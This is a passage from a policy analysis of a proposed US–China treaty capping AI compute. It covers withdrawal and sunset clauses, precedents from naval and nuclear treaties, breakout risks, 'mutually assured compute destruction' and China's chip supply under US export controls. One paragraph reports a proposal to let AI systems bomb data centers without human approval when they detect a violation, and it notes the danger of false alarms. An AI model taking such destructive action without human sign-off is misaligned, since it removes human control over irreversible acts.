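Plan A avoids giving the leader a head start by limiting what AI systems can do and raising that limit for every country at once. A laboratory that solved a safety problem first could not go ahead alone, and it would have to publish its solution. *AI 2040* describes the result as companies in several countries "scaling slowly and safely together". The most important safety condition is the open-ended pause in the mid-2030s, when the ceiling stays where it is because of uncertainty about safety. But the governments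 still have to agree on what counts as safe, and the scenario's dispute over continual learning shows how hard that could be.

Kaplan's disclosure creates a problem for this plan. Publishing algorithms is reasonably safe if only large, monitored data centers can use them to train dangerous models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this condition may no longer hold if frontier models take fewer than 10^26 operations. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, could perform that many in about five months at 40% of its peak speed. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models and not necessarily the strongest. He guesses that matching the first version of Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations even with the latest methods.

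If Nesov is right, monitors have only a little time left. With sixfold annual efficiency gains, a year later the same hidden cluster could do the job in under a month. The countries in Plan A could keep more algorithms secret, but open research is a large part of what the plan offers China.

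## Sunset, review and withdrawal clauses

Nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous AI model will need in five years, so the parties to a compute cap would probably want ways to change it or end it. Treaties commonly use three kinds of clause for this, and each offers something to a country that is behind:

- A sunset clause ends the treaty, or one of its limits, on a fixed date. A country that accepts a lower limit then knows when it will lapse.
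- A review clause obliges the parties to meet at a set time, or after a stated event, to reconsider the terms. It guarantees a meeting but not a better deal.
- A withdrawal clause lets a party leave lawfully, usually after giving notice.

The trailing power would want a freeze to end early, but it would want an equal ceiling to last, because the leader's standstill lets it catch up. Suppose the leader waits at 100 units of compute while the trailing power grows from 10 units by 50% a year. After five years the trailing power would have 76 units. If the treaty ended then, the leader could start building again while it was still ahead.

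### What earlier treaties promised

| Treaty | Term | Reopening the terms | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until someone ended it | Conference on new technology after eight years | Two years' notice |
| Second London Naval Treaty, 1936 | To the end of 1942 | Escalator clauses, and a conference in 1941 | Suspension in wartime |
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Five years | Continuing talks on a replacement | Six months' notice |
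| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then a decision on extending it | Conference every five years | Three months' notice |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, plus an extension of up to five | Joint commission | Three months' notice |

The three nuclear agreements allow a party to withdraw only if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its "supreme interests". Each party judges this for itself, so in practice the notice period restrains it more than this condition does. The United States used similar clauses to leave the treaties on missile defenses in 2002 and intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Each time, it left six months after giving notice.

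The Interim Agreement is the nearest model for a freeze that China might accept. The United States had fewer missile launchers and agreed to the lower number for only five years. Its chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, also warned the Soviets that without a fuller agreement by then, Washington might have grounds to leave the missile defense treaty. The two sides agreed on equal ceilings in principle after two and a half years. But the Interim Agreement expired in October 1977 with no replacement signed, and both governments announced that they would keep observing it. The United States also stayed in the missile defense treaty, despite Smith's warning. The sunset gave Washington a bargaining position, but it did not end the American disadvantage in launchers when the five years were up.

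Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries gave up the right to nuclear weapons while five kept theirs. Washington and Moscow wanted the treaty to last forever. Italy and West Germany were among the countries that objected, and the compromise was a conference after 25 years. In 1995 that conference extended the treaty indefinitely and adopted commitments that included finishing a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiators finished the test ban, but it has never entered into force, and the countries without nuclear weapons can no longer threaten to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty lapse. Beijing might therefore prefer a compute cap that expires every few years unless both sides renew it. But Washington could also refuse to renew, perhaps just before China caught up.

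It also matters whether a treaty continues or ends by default. The Washington Naval Treaty would have continued after 1936 if nobody had acted, so Japan had to end it openly by giving notice. Time reported that the world "had long expected" the notice. New START, by contrast, would end unless its parties replaced it. They used the one permitted extension in 2021, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, although the treaty had no suspension clause. It expired in February 2026. Astral Codex Ten cites this history, and the much shorter life of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, as evidence that a compute agreement should aim to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

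### Limits that change when someone else builds

An escalator clause loosens a limit when a stated event occurs, either automatically or at one party's request. The Second London Naval Treaty restricted battleship guns to 14 inches, but allowed 16 inches if any country that had signed the Washington treaty failed to accept the 14-inch limit by April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit rose. The Americans gave their new battleships 16-inch guns, but the British had already ordered 14-inch guns and kept that size. Under another clause, a party that felt threatened by foreign cruiser construction could resume building large cruisers after notifying the others, who then gained the same right. In 1938 the parties also raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons because Japan would not say what it was building.

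A compute treaty could have an escalator clause tied to third countries' compute. If data centers in the Persian Gulf passed a stated size, for example, the American and Chinese ceilings could rise by the same amount. The treaty would survive the build-up, but it would restrain AI less.

The 1936 treaty also had a rule that a compute treaty would badly need. A party could depart from the treaty's terms if circumstances changed, but another party's construction within the agreed limits did not count as a change. Without a similar rule, an American president could cite China's permitted growth toward the ceiling as the extraordinary event that justified leaving. A determined president could still leave under such a rule, but would have more trouble blaming China.

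### What research on treaty design finds

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Barbara Koremenos modeled governments that don't know how an agreement will divide the gains. They can sign for a limited time, learn how it works out, and then renegotiate. A limited term becomes more attractive as that uncertainty grows and less attractive as renegotiation gets harder. She used the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a case study.

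A simple calculation, which is not her model, shows the tradeoff. Suppose each renegotiation costs k, and that between renegotiations the terms drift away from what both sides would accept, with a variance that grows by σ² a year. If the yearly cost of drift equals its variance, a term of N years has an average cost per year of

k ÷ N + σ²N ÷ 2

which is lowest when N = √(2k) ÷ σ. If σ is ten times as large, the best term is a tenth as long. The Washington treaty was in force for about 13 years. If the balance of compute drifted ten times as fast as the balance of naval power, the equivalent term would be 16 months. Reviews would have to come faster as well. At recent growth rates, world compute would increase about 2,000-fold in the eight years that the Washington treaty allowed before its conference on technology.

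Koremenos tested her ideas more broadly in *The Continent of International Law* (2016), using a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, covering security, economics, the environment and human rights. Governments were more likely to choose a limited term when they were uncertain about who would gain. This supports the idea that a sunset can help cautious governments sign. It is weaker evidence that a sunset makes a treaty succeed, because governments choose their clauses to suit the problem, and most of the agreements do not limit the power of two rivals.

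In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from roughly 5,400 multilateral agreements registered since 1945, so leaving a treaty is a regular part of international law. He argues that an exit clause works like insurance, since governments join more readily, and may promise more, if they can leave when things go badly. But if leaving is too easy, they may quit whenever compliance becomes burdensome, and other governments will hesitate to rely on them. Few of those treaties limited arms, and none gave a weaker country time to catch up with its main rival.

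A short agreement lets the parties correct mistakes, but it also makes them renegotiate while their relative power is changing. This would worsen the commitment problem, in which the leading power cannot trust the trailing power's promise to stop at parity.

### Leaving just before parity, or just after

An exit clause that reassures China could also help it exploit the agreement. China could add compute up to the common ceiling while the United States added none, then give notice and keep building. The National Institute for Public Policy, a defense think tank in Virginia, argues that China gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. The institute compares this to how Germany carried out the Treaty of Versailles and how the Soviet Union approached nuclear arms control.

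North Korea is a more direct example of a state that left. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The treaty had allowed it to run civilian reactors. But North Korea had also hidden nuclear activity from inspectors for years, so its case is as much about inspections as about the right to leave.

The leading side can withdraw too. The Iran deal restricted the weaker side's nuclear program, with some limits ending after ten years and others after fifteen. Donald Trump called the sunset provisions "totally unacceptable" when he withdrew in May 2018, years before any of those limits ended. He did not have to give notice because the deal was a political commitment, not a treaty. A compute agreement might take the same form, since a treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate.

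With a proper notice period, the leader has to decide earlier. In the example, a trailing power growing 2.5-fold a year reaches parity after about two and a half years. To get out before then, the leader has to give notice by these dates:

| Notice period | Last day for the leader to give notice | Trailing power's compute on that day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | After 2.3 years | 80 |
| 6 months | After 2 years | 63 |
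| 1 year | After 1.5 years | 40 |
| 2 years | After 0.5 years | 16 |

If withdrawal took three months' notice, an American president could wait until China had four fifths as much compute as the United States and still leave with a lead, but a two-year notice period would force the president to decide on withdrawal while China had less than a fifth. Beijing should therefore want a long notice period while it is building. After parity it might prefer a short one, while Washington would want a long one to keep China at the ceiling. They could agree on two years both before and after parity, so that each side would have to wait when it most wanted to leave.

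### How much warning a notice period gives

The limits still apply during a notice period, so its main use is to give the other side time to prepare. Whether that is enough time depends on how long the other side needs to resume building. Battleships took years to build. Japan laid down the Yamato in November 1937, almost a year after the naval limits ended, and the ship entered service four years later. Data centers can be built much faster. Elon Musk's xAI said it built the first phase of its Colossus data center in Memphis, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days. But Colossus was in an existing factory building, and a gigawatt-scale site usually takes a year or more.

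Suppose that a country prepares its buildings, power supply and chip orders before giving notice. Its rival starts preparing only when the notice arrives. The country that leaves can then install chips alone for this long:

| Notice period | Rival needs 4 months | Rival needs 1 year | Rival needs 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 9 months | 21 months |
| 6 months | none | 6 months | 18 months |
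| 1 year | none | none | 1 year |
| 2 years | none | none | none |

At 2.6-fold growth a year, a country's compute would double in nine months and grow more than fivefold in 21. New START's three months' notice for withdrawal would therefore be too short for a cap on total chips, unless inspectors also watched construction sites and chip orders. Two years' notice would probably be enough.

A long standstill would also make the United States slower to respond if China left the agreement. Large American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), and a long standstill would shrink the workforce and supply chain that this money supports.

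Limits on single training runs work differently, because the machines already exist. The largest known runs took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The Horinger data center, working at 40% of its peak speed, could perform that many in 90 days, and Colossus 2 could in less than a week. A country could start a prohibited run on the day its withdrawal notice expired, but so could its rival, so the danger is a secret violation, which gives the other side no notice.

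If the leader can store the compute it cuts, it has another shortcut to expanding after withdrawal. The Washington treaty, reprinted in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), required each navy to make its surplus ships unfit for combat within six months and to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets within 18. If a compute treaty required the United States to cut from 100 units to 50 but let it keep the other 50 in a warehouse, the United States could double its compute within weeks of leaving, while China, with nothing in storage, would have to build more.

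### Plan A's answer: destroying what the deal produced

Plan A tries to remove the reward for breakout. In a passage that hardlyworking1 quotes in *Executive summary*, China puts its new data centers in Canada and the United States puts its own in Mongolia, where the rival's forces could easily reach them. If the deal dissolves, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese centers, and China destroys its machines to keep them out of American hands. In Mongolia, the roles are reversed. Forethought describes a second safeguard, in which each country's chips stop working unless the other side keeps sending encrypted "continue" messages.

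The scenario calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) that states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. Under Plan A, both countries agree to be vulnerable, which makes that threat easier to carry out.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a collapse of the deal should return things "to the pre-deal status quo". By 2040, a full exchange would destroy more than 99.9% of each country's compute, leaving only the chips from before the deal, which stay in storage.

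This protects the leader much better than the trailing power. If the United States cheats and China responds by destroying American data centers, China loses its own and goes back to a tenth of American compute. Forethought points out that this reverses nuclear deterrence, in which each side holds back because an attack would bring retaliation. Here the victim of a violation has to start the destruction, knowing that it will suffer too. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, or the violator could rebuild quickly.

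A government that deliberated for a few days could also respond too late, because an intelligence explosion might take only days with the compute available late in the scenario. Forethought suggests programming AI systems to bomb the data centers without human approval if they detect a violation. That would remove the delay, but a false alarm could then destroy both economies.

Friedman argues that vulnerable data centers give governments a reason to strike first. A country that can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack has less reason to do so. Exposed data centers on foreign soil offer no such protection, so in a crisis each government might seize or sabotage the other's before losing its own. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that a government might trigger the destruction of both sides' data centers for ordinary advantage. Beijing could gain from this if China's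 economy depended less on AI chips than America's. A dangerous AI project would also be harder to identify than a missile launch, which radar can detect, because experts might disagree for weeks about whether the project was dangerous.

These objections are strongest late in the deal, when the data centers are worth most. In the first year or two, losing them would hurt much less, and the threat would be more believable. The host countries would also have to agree. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a critic who cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centers on the grounds that their country is a soft target. Mowshowitz thinks they might if the money was good enough.

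A milder version could apply only to chips that one side had sold the other under the agreement. These chips would need regular renewal codes to keep working, and a country that left the agreement would lose the use of them but keep the machines it had made itself. This would deter breakout less, but neither government would have to give the other power over most of its economy.

According to Friedman, the plan's authors estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year. A trailing power that needed two and a half years to reach parity would then face a 15% chance of collapse or serious impairment before it got there, and one that needed 5.7 years would face a 31% chance. Larsen wants more serious research on how often such deals decline and how closely past agreements resemble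 one this large.

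## Whether China could fill its headroom under US chip controls

The examples so far assume that China can add compute as fast as an agreement permits. In practice, China also has to get the chips, and the United States has been trying to make that difficult since 2022.

The Institute for Progress's estimate of China's compute is about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, excluding chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. If a treaty counted only those 3.6 million, a common ceiling of 20 million would leave China 16.4 million of headroom. China's usable headroom is the part it can obtain enough chips, power and money to fill. Over three years, that could be less than a fifth of the total headroom if China had to rely on its own factories, or all of it if supply were plentiful.

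### From wafer to working data center

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that China's main short-term bottleneck is making advanced chips in volume. Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these, and US-led controls keep them out of China. Chinese foundries use older deep ultraviolet machines and expose the same layer several times to get similarly fine lines. Each extra exposure takes time and makes faulty chips more likely. SMIC, China's leading foundry, has begun testing a Chinese-made deep ultraviolet machine, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine. Chan thinks commercial use of the prototype is probably years away.

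Yield, the share of chips that work, matters as much as the number of wafers. A standard wafer has room for about 65 processor dies of 800 square millimeters each, and some chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910C, join two dies. For illustration, 10,000 wafers would produce about 160,000 two-die chips if half the dies worked, but about 100,000 if 30% did. According to a Nikkei report that Chan cites, SMIC, its rival Hua Hong and foundries linked to Huawei want to increase their advanced wafer output fivefold within one to two years. If yields fell as they expanded, their chip output would grow less than fivefold.

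Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. South Korean and American companies make most of the world's supply, and US controls restrict its export to China. If Chinese memory makers fell behind the foundries, finished processors would sit in storage. Packaging plants attach the processor and memory to a common base, and a mistake at this step can ruin working parts.

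Developers also have to be able to use the chips. Most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving it to another company's chips takes engineers time and often leaves some of the new chips' speed unused. Chan says Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, is more compatible with CUDA and therefore easier to switch to. Huawei also makes up for weaker chips by linking hundreds of them into one system, though this uses more electricity.

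Power is a smaller obstacle for China than chips, but filling the headroom would take a lot of power. Running 16.4 million H100-equivalents would need about 34 gigawatts at the Horinger data center's 2.1 kilowatts each. That is more than the roughly 24 gigawatts that all of China's data centers have now. With chips as efficient as Nvidia's B200, the same computing power would need 13 gigawatts. China's grid is growing fast enough to supply either amount over several years.

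Money could be harder to find. At Horinger's estimated cost of about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, filling the headroom would cost $1.3 trillion. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026. Better chips would lower the cost per unit, but China would still need much more investment than its companies have announced.

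### How many chips China makes

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ widely. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) note in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* that the Trump administration put it at 200,000 Ascend chips and the research firm SemiAnalysis at about 800,000. For 2026, Chan reported plans for 750,000 Ascend 950PRs and 500,000 chips from Cambricon, another Chinese designer.

The lowest-sounding figure for 2026 comes from Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he wrote that China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms that year. He gave no method. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and the total grew 2.6-fold in 2026, it would add 32 million. American firms design nearly all of those chips, so 2%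 comes to about 640,000 H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Trump administration, Huawei in 2025 | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, Huawei in 2025 | 800,000 | 610,000 |
| Huawei's and Cambricon's plans for 2026 | 1.25 million | 630,000 to 950,000 |
| McGuire, all of China in 2026 | none given | about 640,000 |

The 2025 conversions and the upper 2026 figure are based on every chip being an Ascend 910C, worth 0.76 of an H100. The lower 2026 figure is based on each chip being worth half an H100, which is roughly what Huawei's published specification for the 950PR implies.

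Measured this way, McGuire's estimate is close to the Chinese companies' own plans, which come to between 2% and 3% of American output. But the 2% covers only one year's production. China's total stock is larger relative to America's, roughly a tenth by Phillips-Robins and Tan's estimate, because it also includes imported and smuggled chips and those made in earlier years. An American official who cited the 2% to show how far behind China is would exaggerate the gap in total stock, which is the gap that matters for a stock cap.

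The 2025 estimates are harder to reconcile. ChinaTalk's count of about 900,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese-made chips in use by early 2026 fits the higher estimate better, since China would have needed several years to accumulate that many at 150,000 a year. The 2026 figures are company plans from the spring, which the companies may not have met. As late as November, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick et al., 2026) said that China could not make enough advanced AI chips for its own companies.

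### What Beijing plans to build

In June, Tom's Hardware reported that Beijing had drafted a plan, running to 2028, for a $295 billion national grid of AI data centers with 80% Chinese chips (James, 2026, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*). The report warned that the plan could run into the limits of Chinese chip production.

A rough calculation supports that warning. At Horinger's cost, $295 billion would buy about 3.7 million H100-equivalents. If Chinese chips provided 80% of that and the builders installed them in 2027 and 2028, Chinese chipmakers would have to supply about 1.5 million a year to this one project. Their combined plans for 2026 came to less than 1 million for all customers. If chips were cheaper, the same money would buy more computing power, but the chipmakers would have to supply even more.

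Meeting China's official 2030 target of 9,800 exaflops would also use no more than about half of a common ceiling of 20 million H100-equivalents. The target equals about 5 million H100-equivalents if it refers to 8-bit operations and about 10 million if it refers to 16-bit ones.

### What US rules allow in December 2026

Imports could close some of the gap. American rules distinguish between several ways of getting foreign chips:

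| Route | US rule in early December 2026 | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell chips and better, shipped to China | License required, with a presumption that officials will refuse | Congress may add a ban |
| H200s and similar chips, shipped to China | License required, with each application judged on its merits | Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Chips for Chinese-owned companies in other countries | License required, with a presumption of refusal | Some buyers evade the rule |
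| Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | License required above a size threshold, since November 19 | Suppliers are cutting back |

The H200 rule took effect on January 15. It covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, or about 1.3 H100s, and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The B200 far exceeds the processing limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or take foundry capacity from American customers. An independent US laboratory must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

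CNAS estimates that the rule's limit of half the number sold in the United States would allow China up to 850,000 H200s. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the possible total as high as 2 million. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 but has more memory, so either total would add substantially to China's 3.6 million H100-equivalents.

China has bought far fewer chips than CNAS thought the rule allowed. In July, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the CNAS estimate. In November, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to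 China Despite US Approval*).

Beijing is partly responsible for the low sales. It had blocked imports of the H200, and in August it began approving them case by case, starting with ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) says each company's American license reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. That meant sending them to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

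The Chinese government also objects when Washington restricts sales. In July it denounced three bills in Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). These positions are compatible if Beijing wants to protect Huawei's home market while keeping access to the foreign tools that Chinese foundries use. One of the three bills targets those tools.

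All three may soon become law. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, backed them on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), and congressional leaders plan to attach them to the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what they would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access from China and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
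- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sold abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking tools by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. Companies would need US permission to service restricted machines already in China.

The MATCH Act could have the longest-lasting effect. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's revenue this year, so Chinese foundries evidently still buy many foreign tools, and the tools they already own need spare parts and maintenance.

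The Chip Security Act could help inspectors verify a future cap, because a system for tracking exported chips would also help count them. But a version that a House committee passed in March gives the government up to a year to require the new safeguards and lets officials choose periodic audits instead of electronic tracking. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could move chips before an expected audit.

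### Rented and smuggled chips

The Commerce Department's November rule targets the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad. It is meant to stop these companies from getting around the limits on shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.

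The licensing threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips across several linked sites. Renting a million H100-equivalents without a license would take more than 1,300 separate data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a license, or they risk losing access to future exports.

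The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. It also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made or packaged abroad. But Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from China, as *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out.

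Foreign companies also run Chinese models on American chips for their own customers. Bresnick and his colleagues found at least 16 providers outside China offering DeepSeek's latest model. A Chinese developer can therefore reach users abroad without filling any of China's headroom, but the developer does not control those chips or use them for its own research.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Nanos and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents if the chips were all H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, or 1.9 million if they were all B200s. Epoch AI's median estimate through 2025 was 660,000 H100-equivalents.

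Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan records shipping to China. Much of that gap has an innocent explanation. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sent them, so a server that passes through Malaysia counts only in China's figure. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell.

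The prices are more suspicious, because servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical of machines with eight advanced AI chips. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 each, that would be about 27,500 servers, holding 220,000 H100-equivalents if they contain H100s or 550,000 if they contain B200s. The prices can't prove what was inside each machine, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December that smugglers take computers with Nvidia chips into China.

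Both channels may now shrink. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and some data center operators there are trying to sell their chips. China's 2027 supply could therefore fall well short of what analysts expected in October.

### Years to the ceiling

Earlier examples multiplied China's total stock by a constant factor each year. A model based on supply is more useful here, because what China can add depends on its factories and imports rather than on what it already owns. Let H be the headroom, a the supply in the first year, and g the factor by which yearly supply grows. China reaches the ceiling after

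T = ln(1 + H(g − 1) ÷ a) ÷ ln g

years. Suppose an agreement starts at the end of 2026, when China has 3.6 million H100-equivalents. The United States, growing 2.6-fold from 14 million, has about 36 million. A ceiling of 20 million would force it to make large cuts, while one of 36 million would only stop its growth.

| Supply | First year | Growth in yearly supply | Added in three years | Years to 20 million | Years to 36 million |
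|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 million | 1.2-fold | 2.9 million | 8.9 | 12.1 |
| Middle | 2 million | 1.5-fold | 9.5 million | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| High | 4 million | 1.5-fold | 19 million, if the ceiling allows | 2.8 | 4.0 |

In the low case, China relies on its own chips, and controls on chipmaking tools slow its foundries. In the middle case, its foundries grow faster and it gets several hundred thousand foreign chips a year. The high case starts close to the Institute for Progress's forecast that the compute Chinese developers can use would rise by 4.2 million in 2027. That forecast included foreign clouds and came before the November rule, so the high case now probably requires Washington to ease its controls.

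These times are too short if chips wear out. If each chip lasts six years, China would need about 11 years to reach 20 million H100-equivalents in the low case. If its yearly supply didn't grow, it would never get there, because its stock could not exceed six years of supply, or 4.8 million. To maintain 20 million, it would need 3.3 million new H100-equivalents every year.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis, compares American compute with everything available to Chinese firms if there is no cap:

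| US policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, strong Chinese production | 2030, weak Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow Chinese firms to rent from American cloud companies | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Enforce strict controls on chips and rentals | 12 | 5 | 17 |

Under strict controls, weak Chinese production would make the American lead in 2030 more than three times as large as strong production would. If rentals are allowed, it would make the lead less than twice as large. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is between the two, because Washington will probably not commit fully to either policy. Its scenarios also suggest that a schedule should not assume export controls alone will determine China's growth, since Chinese factories may matter more by 2030.

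### Tying chip sales to a cap

An agreement could leave US controls unchanged, or it could use American sales to adjust how fast China catches up. Starting from the low case and a ceiling of 20 million, the main options compare as follows:

| Link to chip policy | What China may buy | Years to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| No relief | Nothing | 8.9 |
| Yearly import quota | 1 million H100-equivalents a year | 6.7 |
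| Larger yearly quota | 2 million a year | 5.1 |
| Sales that keep the United States 8 times ahead | Nothing | 8.9 |
| Relief earned by compliance | Nothing for two years, then 2 million a year | 6.1 |

If Washington keeps its chip controls in full, China builds up to the compute ceiling with its own chips. This option requires the least from Congress but keeps the US at a standstill the longest.

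Chips bought under a yearly quota would count toward the common ceiling, so China could add compute sooner without ending up with more. They would also be easier to verify than smuggled or Chinese-made chips, since inspectors could record each chip's serial number at the point of sale. The quota would have to be a commitment to be very useful. Under the present H200 rule, American officials can refuse any application, and exporters can't sell to China if doing so would delay American customers' orders. Beijing would also have to let its companies use the quota. If it kept most imports in Hong Kong again, a quota of 2 million chips a year might add very little to China's compute.

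Phillips-Robins and Tan propose that Washington aim to keep about 8 or 9 times as much compute as China and sell chips only up to that ratio. They put the current ratio between 9 and 12 to one. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wants a stricter cutoff of 10 to one. If U is American compute, F is Chinese compute and r is the target ratio, the sales allowed are

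U ÷ r − F.

If the United States had 36 million H100-equivalents and China had 3.6 million, a required US-to-China ratio of 8 would allow sales of 900,000 to China, and a ratio of 10 would allow none. Under a common ceiling of 20 million, a ratio of 8 would allow sales only if China had fewer than 2.5 million. China already has more than that, so the rule would block all sales for as long as the cap lasted.

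The 8-to-one rule would be more generous to China without a cap. If American compute grew 2.6-fold in the next year, to about 94 million, the rule would let China have 11.7 million. After adding 0.8 million of its own chips, China could buy about 7.3 million more. Even Moolenaar's rule would allow about 5 million. Phillips-Robins and Tan designed their policy to preserve an American lead, so it doesn't suit a treaty meant to end that lead. Negotiators could adapt it by lowering the ratio on set dates, from 8 to 4, then to 2 and finally to 1, so that export licenses let China catch up in stages.

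Phillips-Robins and Tan would also limit sales to chips that match what China can already make in volume. The H200 has about 32% more processing power than the Ascend 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth. A cap measured in H100-equivalents would not count the extra memory bandwidth, so a limit on chip quality could still be useful alongside it.

Their proposal needs an estimate of China's compute, and they admit that this estimate is hard to produce. If American analysts thought China had 2.5 million H100-equivalents when it actually had 3.6 million, an 8-to-one rule would allow sales of 2 million more instead of 900,000. They warn that an annual estimate could wrongly approve or block a whole year of orders. Inspected declarations under a treaty would reduce this problem.

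Under the fourth approach, China would earn access to US chips by complying. For example, Washington might allow sales of H200s after China declared its data centers, and of better chips after two years of clean inspections. China would have more reason to cooperate with inspectors, and the United States could stop sales if inspectors found hidden machines.

Selling chips to China raises its supply directly, whereas selling it chipmaking tools makes its domestic supply grow faster. If better tools increased that growth from 1.2-fold to 1.5-fold a year in the low case, China would reach 20 million in six years instead of nine. But China would keep the factories if the agreement collapsed. Washington would therefore have more leverage if it sold chips first and tools later, since China would need replacement chips every few years. Controlling maintenance of the tools would also preserve some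 leverage.

A president might not be able to promise either kind of sale. If the AI Overwatch Act became law in December 2026, its ban on Blackwell-class sales would last until at least June 2028. Congress could also try to block licenses for weaker chips. Any agreement that depended on those sales would need congressional support from the start.

### What an unreachable ceiling is worth

A ceiling that China can't reach could still help it, because the same ceiling stops the United States. Under a ceiling of 36 million H100-equivalents, China would have 6.5 million after three years if its supply were low, and the American lead would fall from 10 to one to about 5.5 to one. Without an agreement, the lead reaches 17 to one in 2030 in Rhodium's scenario with strict controls and weak Chinese production. The two calculations count Chinese compute differently, but the gap is too large for that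 to explain much of it.

Headroom contributes little to this benefit. If the ceiling were 200 million instead of 36 million, China would have six times as much headroom, but the United States could keep growing its compute at the recent rate for almost two more years. After three years, the ratio would be about 31 to one. A Chinese government that doubted its chip industry could fill the extra headroom should therefore prefer a lower ceiling.

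China would still depend on the agreement lasting. At the yearly risk implied by Plan A's forecast, there would be a 55% chance in the low case that the cap would collapse or become seriously impaired before China reached 36 million. The United States could then resume building with many more chips and a stronger industry than China.

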